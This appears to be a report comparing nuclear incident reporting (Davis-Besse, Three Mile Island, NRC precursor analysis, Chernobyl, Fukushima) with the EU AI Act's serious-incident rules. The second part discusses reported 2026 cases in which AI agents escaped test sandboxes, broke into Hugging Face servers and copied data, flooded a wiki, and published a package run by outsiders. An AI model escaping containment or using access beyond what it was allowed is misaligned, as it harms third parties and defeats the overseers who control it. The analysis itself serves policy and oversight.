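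INPO has no legal power to close a plant. It has influence because chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and because the industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Each company has good reason to care about its competitors' safety, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), formed in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, does similar work internationally. Nearly all companies that run commercial nuclear power stations are members. They exchange event reports and send staff to review one another's plants. Like INPO, WANO keeps its reviews confidential.

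The operator of an American plant must file a public Licensee Event Report with the NRC for any event that meets the threshold, whatever it also tells INPO in confidence. Alongside this public record, INPO's private system provides frank criticism and peer pressure. In countries where the regulator publishes little, outsiders may have only an INES rating and a short description of the event.

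## What nuclear notification achieved and where it failed

The American system of written event reports was already running in 1977, when it received a report of a close precursor to the Three Mile Island accident and made almost no use of it. On 24 September that year, the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping after the pressure had fallen. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did 18 months later.

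The Davis-Besse crew misread their instruments as showing plenty of water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling pumps. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and shut a second valve on the same pipe. The reactor had been at only 9 per cent power, so the fuel survived. On 28 March 1979 the crew at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor near full power. Their valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the fuel melted.

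### What happened to the Davis-Besse report

The operator of Davis-Besse, in Ohio, filed its report on 7 October 1977, only 13 days after the event. In a later study, the NRC lists the component involved as a valve and the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. That is correct, but other plants mainly needed to know that the crew had decided to cut back the cooling water, because fitting a new relay at Davis-Besse did nothing to stop crews elsewhere from doing the same.

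The operator, the reactor's manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC each analysed the event. Callan (1998), the NRC's top staff official, concedes in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* that the commission's own analysis was not comprehensive and that nobody passed the lessons to the operator of Three Mile Island. A nearly identical event had occurred in 1974 at Beznau in Switzerland, but the NRC heard about it only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

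President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate Three Mile Island. Its October 1979 report described a memorandum that a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written 13 months before the accident. He warned that operators at Davis-Besse had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, that doing so under other conditions could cause a very serious accident, and that plants needed clear instructions. His proposal stalled inside the company over a technical objection, and no new instructions went out before the accident.

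The NRC was poorly equipped to spot warnings in the reports it received. According to Callan, a 1975 reorganisation had dismantled the office that evaluated event reports. Reporting thresholds differed from plant to plant and did not separate significant events from trivial ones, so the NRC received far more data than it could analyse. In 1978 Congress's audit office told the NRC that it had no systematic way of learning from reports. The commissioners asked their staff for a briefing on the problem in February 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident happened before they received it.

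The operator had a duty to report and complied quickly. Similarly, OpenAI's teams failed to put their observations together before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

The Kemeny Commission wanted the industry to gather and analyse operating experience from every plant and circulate the results quickly. The industry founded INPO in December 1979, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* recounts. In July, before the commission reported its findings, the NRC's commissioners had approved a new Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data (AEOD) with direct access to the agency's top official. The NRC's *Task I.E* describes several other measures adopted after the accident, most of which address a gap that the Davis-Besse case had exposed.

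| Gap before the accident | Response |
|---|---|
| No NRC office studied event reports as its main job | AEOD, approved in July 1979 |
| Single operators could not screen every other plant's events | A central screening network, which INPO joined in 1980 and took over in 1981 |
| The NRC missed foreign events such as Beznau | An exchange of incident reports through the NEA, from 1980 |
| The regulator and the industry might duplicate or miss each other's work | An agreement to share results, June 1981 |
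| Plants worked to different reporting thresholds | A common rule for written reports, July 1983 |

INPO's network shows why someone has to fund the reading of incident reports as well as the writing. When the NRC endorsed the network in 1982, it noted that this would save each operator from hiring a large staff to sift raw reports from the whole industry.

AEOD lasted 20 years. Callan's 1998 paper proposed abolishing it and moving its work to other offices, which he expected to save about ten full-time posts in the 2000 financial year. He argued that INPO now did much of the same work, reporting rules had improved, and the remaining NRC offices could keep an independent view. These arguments were reasonable, and the commission's original design did deliberately include duplication. The NRC had abolished the office by November 1999, as it told operators in *Sources of Information Previously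 Published in the AEOD Annual Report* (1999), and the office's annual report also ended.

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. An NRC task force concluded that the commission, the operator and the industry had failed to review and follow up on relevant operating experience. The abolition of AEOD does not fully explain this failure, because the corrosion had started years earlier, while the office still existed. But in 25 years the NRC had twice dismantled the unit that read its event reports, both times during a quiet period.

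### How the NRC puts a number on a near miss

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close an incident came to damaging the reactor core, so that events as different as a stuck valve and a failed generator can be compared. The NRC set the programme up in 1979 in response to an expert review from September 1978, before the accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's first major report appeared in June 1982, nearly five years after the Davis-Besse event.

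The programme uses two measures, depending on the type of event. When something actually disrupted the plant, such as a power cut, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. To do this, they mark the equipment that failed as failed in a computer model of that plant and leave everything else with its usual chance of failing.

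Suppose that a plant loses its outside power supply and needs one of two diesel generators to keep cooling the reactor. Each generator fails once in 50 attempts, and if both are out, staff fail to restore power in time once in 20. With both generators available and independent of each other, the probability of core damage is:

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{20} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

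If one generator is already broken when the power goes out, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to $1 \times 10^{-3}$, or one in a thousand. The reactor is undamaged in both cases, but the second event is 50 times more likely to lead to an accident.

The other measure covers equipment that was out of order while nothing called for it. Here analysts calculate the *increase in core damage probability* over the time the fault lasted. In simplified form:

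$$\Delta P \approx (f_{\text{fault}} - f_{\text{normal}}) \times T$$

Here $f$ is the expected frequency of core damage per year, with and without the fault, and $T$ is how long the fault lasts, in years. If a broken generator raises the frequency from 2 to 4 in 100,000 per year and stays broken for 93 days, the probability of core damage rises by about 5 in a million. The frequencies are invented, but the NRC used 93 days for a generator fault at the North Anna station in Virginia in 2024.

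The NRC counts an event as a precursor if either measure reaches one in a million ($10^{-6}$), as an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), and as a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand ($10^{-3}$). For events that upset the plant, the one-in-a-million cut-off can be higher, because the NRC also sets a figure for each plant based on a standard type of breakdown. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives an example from the Waterford station in Louisiana, where a transformer caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire did not count as a precursor because its probability was 6 in a million and Waterford's own cut-off is 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas did count, even though its probability was lower than that of the Waterford fire.

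#### A sum over several events

Because the results are all probabilities of the same outcome, one can add them up. These four come from Hunter's report:

| Reactor and event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sequoyah 1, generator failure, 2023 | $10 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Sequoyah 2, the same failure | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| South Texas 1, loss of outside power, July 2024 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| South Texas 1, faulty relief valve, October 2024 (preliminary) | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
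| **Total** | $22 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The total is the average number of damaged cores to expect from events like these. If the same four situations arose repeatedly, about one round in 45,000 would damage a core. The two Sequoyah entries share a cause. This does not affect the average, but it makes the chance of at least one accident slightly lower if both reactors tend to fail together.

Adding a single event at the "significant" cut-off of one in a thousand brings the total to $1{,}022 \times 10^{-6}$, and the original four then make up about 2 per cent of it. The real data are almost as lopsided. Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, of which two account for roughly 65 per cent of the total risk.

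The same pattern holds over a longer period. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and only 262 had an estimated chance of core damage above one in a million. Three of them, including a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, were above one in ten, so their probabilities sum to at least 0.3. The probabilities of the 236 precursors below one in a thousand would sum to no more than about 0.15, even if each were at the top of its band. A regulator that counted incidents without weighing them would learn little from such data about the risk of a large accident.

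#### What the programme can and cannot detect

Most event reports do not reveal a precursor, and the NRC expects this. In 2024 it received 165 written event reports and screened out 141 after an initial review. Nine events from the remaining 24 reports turned out to be precursors. Inspectors identified a tenth, a generator that failed a test at Waterford in October, for which the operator had issued no event report. Operators' reports therefore missed one of the ten precursors, even in a mature system with resident inspectors and binding thresholds.

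The reports have also supplied much of the data the calculations need. After Three Mile Island, NRC researchers used them to estimate how often pumps, valves and diesel generators fail, and how often a single cause disables several at once. This is perhaps the most solid achievement of American event reporting, and it depended on many reports of minor faults, which a regulator told only about disasters would not have had.

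The programme excludes some events by design. For example, the NRC screens out events that would matter only after the core was already damaged, so a weakness in the containment building could be very important to people living nearby and still score nothing. The models also depend on someone having thought of the relevant chain of failures.

The NRC has also used the results to measure its own performance. One of its goals was to have no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999). A later NRC annual report still listed the 2002 event at Davis-Besse as the most recent significant precursor. Hunter argues that the absence of a rising trend shows that current oversight works. The past decade supports this argument, with fewer precursors than any other ten-year period since the programme began. But a flat trend could have other explanations, and failures of emergency diesel generators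 have increased. They accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, which ties the highest three-year total on record.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

American operators told their government about their accidents, but the Soviet government withheld news of Chernobyl from its neighbours. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of the 28th, radiation monitors at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected contamination on a worker's shoes. Staff first suspected their own reactors. Once measurements elsewhere and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, which denied knowing of any accident. Soviet media announced the accident in a few sentences that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

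States adopted the Early Notification Convention five months later. The accident provided the political will, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called for an international warning system in May. The Japan Economic Foundation also credits the accident with speeding up the IAEA's work on safety standards. The drafters worked from voluntary guidelines on reporting releases across borders, which the IAEA had published in January 1985. Those guidelines had not helped Sweden in April, and it is unclear whether a binding treaty would have. Chernobyl would have met any sensible reporting threshold, but the Soviet government was unwilling to admit to the accident.

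### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan tested the convention with a much more open state. In the IAEA's (2011) timeline, the earthquake struck at 05:46 universal time on 11 March 2011. At 06:42 the agency's own earthquake centre alerted its emergency centre to possible damage at four nuclear power stations. The emergency centre reached the Japanese contact point at 07:21 and published the first message for other governments at 08:06, 2 hours and 20 minutes after the earthquake.

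The list of contact points and the round-the-clock emergency centre clearly worked. But the IAEA learned of the danger from its own seismologists, and it made the first contact. Quick notification also did not guarantee good information afterwards. The IAEA had to send liaison officers to Tokyo the following week to improve communication with the Japanese regulator, while its Director General pressed the government for timely information.

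The IAEA records that Japan provided its information under Article 3, the convention's voluntary clause for other nuclear accidents, rather than under its main duty. A state can defend that choice if it believes the release will not endanger people in another country, and Japan is an island nation. But governments wrote the main duty because of Chernobyl, and the worst nuclear accident since then did not lead to a notification under it.

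The severity rating took longer to settle. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at Level 4 on 12 March, then raised it to Level 5 on 18 March and Level 7 on 12 April. The French regulator had publicly called it a Level 6 by 15 March. The final change came after two Japanese authorities had estimated the release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent, both several times the minimum for Level 7. People who followed the headlines could easily have thought the plant had deteriorated in April, but most of the material had escaped in March and the new rating reflected better information about the accident.

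### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an event that could explain it, and none did. Olivier Masson and colleagues later collected more than 1,300 measurements and estimated in a 2019 article that about 250 terabecquerels had escaped. Their evidence suggested a source in the southern Urals, probably the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia. Russian authorities denied that Mayak was responsible. An international commission convened by a Russian institute did not establish a source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

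Monitors detected the release, but no government reported it. Even so, it is not certain that any state broke the convention. The doses in Europe were far too low to threaten health, so a state could argue that the release had no safety significance abroad. A government can also stay silent until it sees how much reaches its neighbours, then decide that the threshold was never met. The convention's wording does not really allow this, but nobody can prove what an unnamed operator expected at the time.

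In both 1986 and 2017, other countries learned of the releases because radioactive material drifted across borders and detectors identified it. If the material had stayed inside Russia, there might have been no public record of the 2017 release.

There seems to be no public tally of how often states have formally invoked the convention, and it isn't clear what should count. Japan's messages under Article 3, for example, were notifications, but not under the binding duty. The IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not a state invokes either of the 1986 conventions, so a low count would not prove that the arrangements go unused. The contact lists and procedures may well have done more good than the legal obligation.

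### Criticism of the INES ratings

Fukushima also drew attention to the top of the INES scale, where it shares Level 7 with Chernobyl even though, by Japanese estimates, it released only about 7 to 12 per cent as much radioactivity. David Smythe, a British geophysicist, argued in *Physics Today* in 2011 that the scale is too coarse for severe accidents and has no way to record anything worse than Level 7. He also thought that it confuses the size of an accident with its effects in a given place, whereas seismologists measure an earthquake's size separately from the shaking it causes at each location. The two can differ for reactors as well, since a reactor can be destroyed without contaminating anyone.

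Smythe proposed to replace the levels with a continuous magnitude:

$$M = \log_{10}(20R)$$

$R$ is the amount released into the air outside the site, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. Each tenfold increase in the release adds exactly 1 to the magnitude, which has no upper limit. Chernobyl's magnitude is 8.0, using the INES manual's figure of 5.4 million terabecquerels, and Fukushima's is between 6.9 and 7.1. A release ten times as large as Chernobyl's would have a magnitude of 9.0 but would still be rated 7 on INES.

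Smythe's formula fixes the problem at the top of the scale but misses events that release no radioactive material, such as the 2006 electrical fault at Forsmark, which is rated Level 2 on INES. The formula is better than INES for comparing catastrophes, but it would be useless for finding precursors.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette compared the INES levels of nuclear events with their financial cost and found the two inconsistent. In an early version, they calculated that Fukushima would need a level of 10 or 11 to match its cost. They also objected that the IAEA does not publish a full historical list of ratings, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the scale. The second objection seems stronger. There is no particular reason for a safety rating to track cost, which depends on land prices, how many people the authorities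 move and what a government shuts down afterwards.

The IAEA answers that INES is a communication tool, not a scientific measurement or a basis for statistics. This addresses much of the criticism from Smythe and the other three authors. It does not help much with Fukushima, where the scale worked poorly as a communication tool. The public got three different ratings in a month, and the highest came after the worst releases were over.

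### How much of the improvement came from reporting

Nuclear power seems to have become safer since the 1970s. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimate that the rate per reactor of events costing more than 20 million dollars dropped significantly after Chernobyl. The median cost of an event fell to less than a third of its earlier level after Three Mile Island. The timing alone does not show whether the reporting systems that grew up after each accident caused these improvements. Within a few years of Three Mile Island, American regulators and operators also changed how they trained crews, laid out control rooms and wrote emergency procedures. Any of these changes could have reduced accidents without more reporting.

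The NRC wrote in its own review that nobody could directly assign a quantified safety benefit to one programme for analysing operational data, and that the benefit came when other projects used the results. The same is probably true of reporting in general. The reports on Davis-Besse identified a real danger in 1977, but they made nobody safer until plants changed what they told their crews, and it took an accident to make them do that.

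There is better evidence that reporting shaped *which* changes followed. The 1978 audit, the expert review of the same year and the IAEA's 1985 guidelines came before the accidents that got their ideas adopted. Without them, governments would probably still have acted, but more slowly and with less idea of what to fix.

Wheatley and his co-authors also found that rare, extreme events dominate the costs. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in their data. Reporting probably helps most with faults that recur often enough to show a pattern, and least with rare, extreme accidents. But even Fukushima had a partial precursor. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais power station in France and disabled safety equipment. The French operator then strengthened its flood defences, but Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, did not make comparable changes.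 TEPCO's own engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach more than 15 metres, well above what the plant could withstand. TEPCO gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. A rule that required only event reports would not have made TEPCO disclose the figure sooner, because it came from a calculation rather than an event.

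## What the EU AI Act treats as a serious incident

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company has to report an event only if it led to one of four kinds of harm, whereas an American nuclear operator has to report a disabled safety system even if no accident followed. The incidents of 2026 fit the Act's definition badly, partly because they did little damage and partly because most happened during tests.

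### Two duties to report

The Act contains two duties, one for AI systems with sensitive uses and one for the most capable models.

| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
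| Deadline in the Act | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| In force since | 2 August 2026, though it probably binds nobody yet | 2 August 2025 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

A provider is the company that develops a system or model and markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include software for recruitment, policing or running critical infrastructure, and safety components in products such as lifts. A model with systemic risk is, roughly, a frontier model. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

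Article 55 is the relevant article for the 2026 incidents, because an agent practising hacking in a sandbox is not a high-risk system like recruitment software. It also applies to American companies, since the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms this.

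Article 55 requires providers to track and document serious incidents, and to report them along with possible corrective measures. A company that never searched its logs would therefore find it harder to excuse a failure to report by saying it did not know about the incident.

### The definition

Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49), which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act. Under it, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four results:

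- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The phrase "incident or malfunctioning" is broad. Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, it covers misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. An agent that leaves its sandbox has certainly behaved unexpectedly. The definition refers to an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models, but this difference probably doesn't matter for agents. The Commission explains in its answers to common questions that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an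 AI system.

"Leads to" is much narrower, because it requires a result. However alarming a near miss is, it is not a serious incident.

The definition covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", and it sets no limit on the number of steps between the system and the harm. If a system misreads a hospital scan and a doctor acts on the reading, the resulting harm counts. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published also acted indirectly, since it did nothing until other people's computers downloaded and ran it.

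Death and injury are the easiest of the four kinds of harm to recognise, and no 2026 incident is known to have caused either. The infrastructure category is narrow because it covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. Read literally, the definition of a serious incident excludes a blackout that engineers repair in two days, unless someone dies or property is seriously damaged.

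The fundamental rights category is the most open-ended. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so an agent that copies people's data without permission could cause an infringement of data protection law. If every such case counted, many small leaks would be reportable. The draft guidance would limit the category to large-scale interference with Charter rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

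The Act sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property and does not specify whether data and software count as property. A company could count the cost of rebuilding its servers as harm to property, while the developer of the agents could argue that nothing was destroyed.

Article 73 also mentions "widespread infringements", which are breaches of EU law that harm, or are likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member states. This category is the closest the EU's reporting rules come to covering an event before it does damage, but Article 55 does not mention it.

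### Deadlines, contents and fines

Article 55 does not specify how many days a company has to report a serious incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter largely copies the deadlines in Article 73 but adds one for cybersecurity.

| What the incident led to | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
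|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | Not included |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The maximum period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (an organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident. Under the Code, it starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The shortest of these limits is two days, compared with the one hour an American nuclear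 operator has to report an emergency.

Both sets of rules separate notification from the incident report. Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement would be useful for AI agents, since a developer that retrains a model or deletes its logs may destroy the evidence. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident.

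Under the Code, a company should send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports include the chain of events, the harm, the model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. The company should also include patterns from its monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss from a report on a serious incident, even though the near miss would not trigger a report by itself.

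The Commission published a template for Article 55 reports in November 2025. It also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

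Providers that fail to report can be fined under either article. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. TNW reports that the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models, which dates from August 2026, also covers refusing corrective measures and supplying incomplete information.

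### Which of these texts are binding

The Act is binding, but signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, though EU lawmakers have since described such codes as having "limited legal effect" and noted that they create no legal presumption of compliance. If OpenAI missed the Code's five-day deadline, it would not automatically break the law, but it would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

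The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models are not binding either, but they show how the Commission reads the Act, and they guide its enforcement. Only the Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation, and it has not yet ruled on what a serious incident is.

The guidance on Article 73 has even less weight because it still seems to be a draft. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 26 September, almost eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). When the Commission later proposed to simplify the Act, it still listed this guidance as under preparation. Lawyers expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published.

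The European Commission (2025) states that its draft does not cover serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, so even a final version would not settle the 2026 cases. The draft's interpretations of the shared definition are helpful, but OpenAI and the AI Office are free to read Article 55 differently.

### What the Digital Omnibus did to Article 73

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Technical standards were behind schedule, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to apply the rules. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

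The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the provision setting the new dates does not mention it, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see who could have a duty under Article 73, so the most sensible reading is that it binds nobody before December 2027. A regulator could argue otherwise, since lawmakers could have postponed Article 73 explicitly and did not.

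Some systems may stay outside the duty for much longer, because the Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Recruitment software sold in 2027 and never significantly redesigned might therefore never be subject to Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For AI in machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, into separate rules that apply by August 2028.

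None of this affects Article 55, which for now is the only one of the two duties likely to require an AI company to report anything.

### Hugging Face, the German wiki and RubyGems

The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest candidate for a serious incident. OpenAI's agents behaved in ways nobody intended, and people outside the company suffered the consequences. If the private data they took included personal data, category (c) could apply, though someone would still have to show whose legal obligation had been infringed. Hugging Face did not necessarily break data protection law by being hacked, and a regulator might look instead at OpenAI, whose agents had no permission to copy the data. Because the amount taken was limited, the copying would probably not meet the draft guidance's large-scale test. The agents also ran code on dozens of servers, which Hugging Face then had to investigate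 and secure. It is debatable whether that amounts to serious harm to property under category (d).

The case is simpler under the Code, because an AI agent breaking into another company's servers is plainly a cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting limit. OpenAI's staff connected their alarm to the intrusion on 20 July, so the first report would have been due by 25 July, or by 4 August under the 15-day limit. OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, but the filing date isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it met either deadline.

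The German wiki is a weaker case. The agents' use of the site was an incident in the broad sense, and somebody may have had to clean up about 18,000 posts. But nobody has shown any theft or measurable damage, and the site was dormant. The episode could have been an important precursor without being a serious incident. TNW points out that an event like this has no obvious reporting deadline, because the model misbehaved but nothing concrete followed.

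Whether the RubyGems case had to be reported depends on disputed facts. If the agents only fetched public information, as OpenAI maintains, there was nothing to report. If they tried to exploit a security flaw and failed, it was a near miss, which the Act does not require companies to report. A successful break-in would probably have triggered the Code's five-day limit, and perhaps the Act's reporting duty as well if it did serious damage. Euractiv reported on 18 September that no formal report had arrived. By that date, the five-day limit had passed but the 15-day limit had not, if OpenAI first learnt of the case when the researchers published on 11 September.

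Euractiv's headline presents the missing RubyGems report as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. It also suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the company reported its worst known case and not the others. That is plausible, although a company that read the definition neutrally could have made the same decisions about the wiki and RubyGems.

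### Whether the Act covers tests at all

A company could also argue that the Act did not cover its agents' conduct during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have raised this objection to the AI Office's handling of the 2026 incidents.

The argument relies on two provisions, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* summarises. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point from the whole Act. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal test, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If that model was not legally a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI had no duty to report what the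 model did.

There are at least four replies, some much better than others.

The best reply to the argument that the exclusion for models not yet on the market applies is that OpenAI used two models. Arnold and Llerena distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the other, unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion does not cover it. Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, but the definition of a serious incident sets no minimum share, and "indirectly" is easy to satisfy. The same reply would work for any of Anthropic's models that were on sale in the EU when they broke into outside systems.

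The Commission also reads "placing on the market" fairly broadly. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model normally counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that relies on an unreleased frontier model for its own work might have to report incidents involving it. But a company's own use counts as "putting into service" only if the system is used in the Union for its intended purpose, and a hacking test in an American data centre does not obviously meet that condition.

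A third reply draws on the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and count everything its provider later develops from that run as the same model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model on sale, which is not publicly known, the two might legally count as the same model.

Finally, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The agents were acting in the real world, but an accidental escape from a simulation doesn't fit this category well, because Article 3(57) defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on how the system performs its intended purpose.

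Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's wording supports both conclusions. Sol's involvement gives the AI Office a good argument that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, the AI Office would have had to rely on the weaker replies.

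A developer might have no duty to report a break-in by its most capable model during testing, but have to report an identical break-in the day after release, which is odd for a law about dangerous models. Exempting ordinary research is defensible, since few people would want every failed experiment reported to regulators, but the exemption is much harder to defend once an experiment has reached someone else's computer.

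### What OpenAI filed and how the AI Office responded

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident and had not formally reported the RubyGems incident by 18 September. Whether it reported the wiki incident is disputed, and a statement by the Commission may explain why. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was answering questions about the wiki on 7 September when he mentioned that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The article does not make clear which incident the report concerned. Journalists could easily have thought he meant the wiki when he was referring to Hugging Face. That would fit both TNW's story about a filing and Euractiv's later statement that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

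Regnier also warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. TNW infers that the Commission is reading the reports for substance.

The AI Office can now do more than read them. Before 2 August 2026 it could only engage with model providers informally. The law firm WSGR lists its powers since then:

- request information and documents;
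- obtain access to a model to evaluate it;
- require corrective measures;
- in serious cases, ask for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall;
- impose fines.

The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with a company about how it is meeting its obligations. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, the office planned to use formal powers if these talks were not enough.

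By 26 August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed several highly publicised hacking incidents, but they went to too many companies to be evidence that the Commission suspected each one of breaking the law.

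On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the AI Office's requests for information cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office evidently thinks it can ask about containment during tests, regardless of how the research exemption affects the duty to report.

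Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent requests for information. Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin that requests had gone out, but did not name the companies. It is unclear whether these requests were new or part of the August mailing.

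The word "investigating" can overstate what had happened. The AI Office used a formal power to request information, but such a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law, as Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses. By mid-October the AI Office had not announced a fine, an order to change a model or a finding of non-compliance. However, the two companies could be fined for incomplete or misleading answers.

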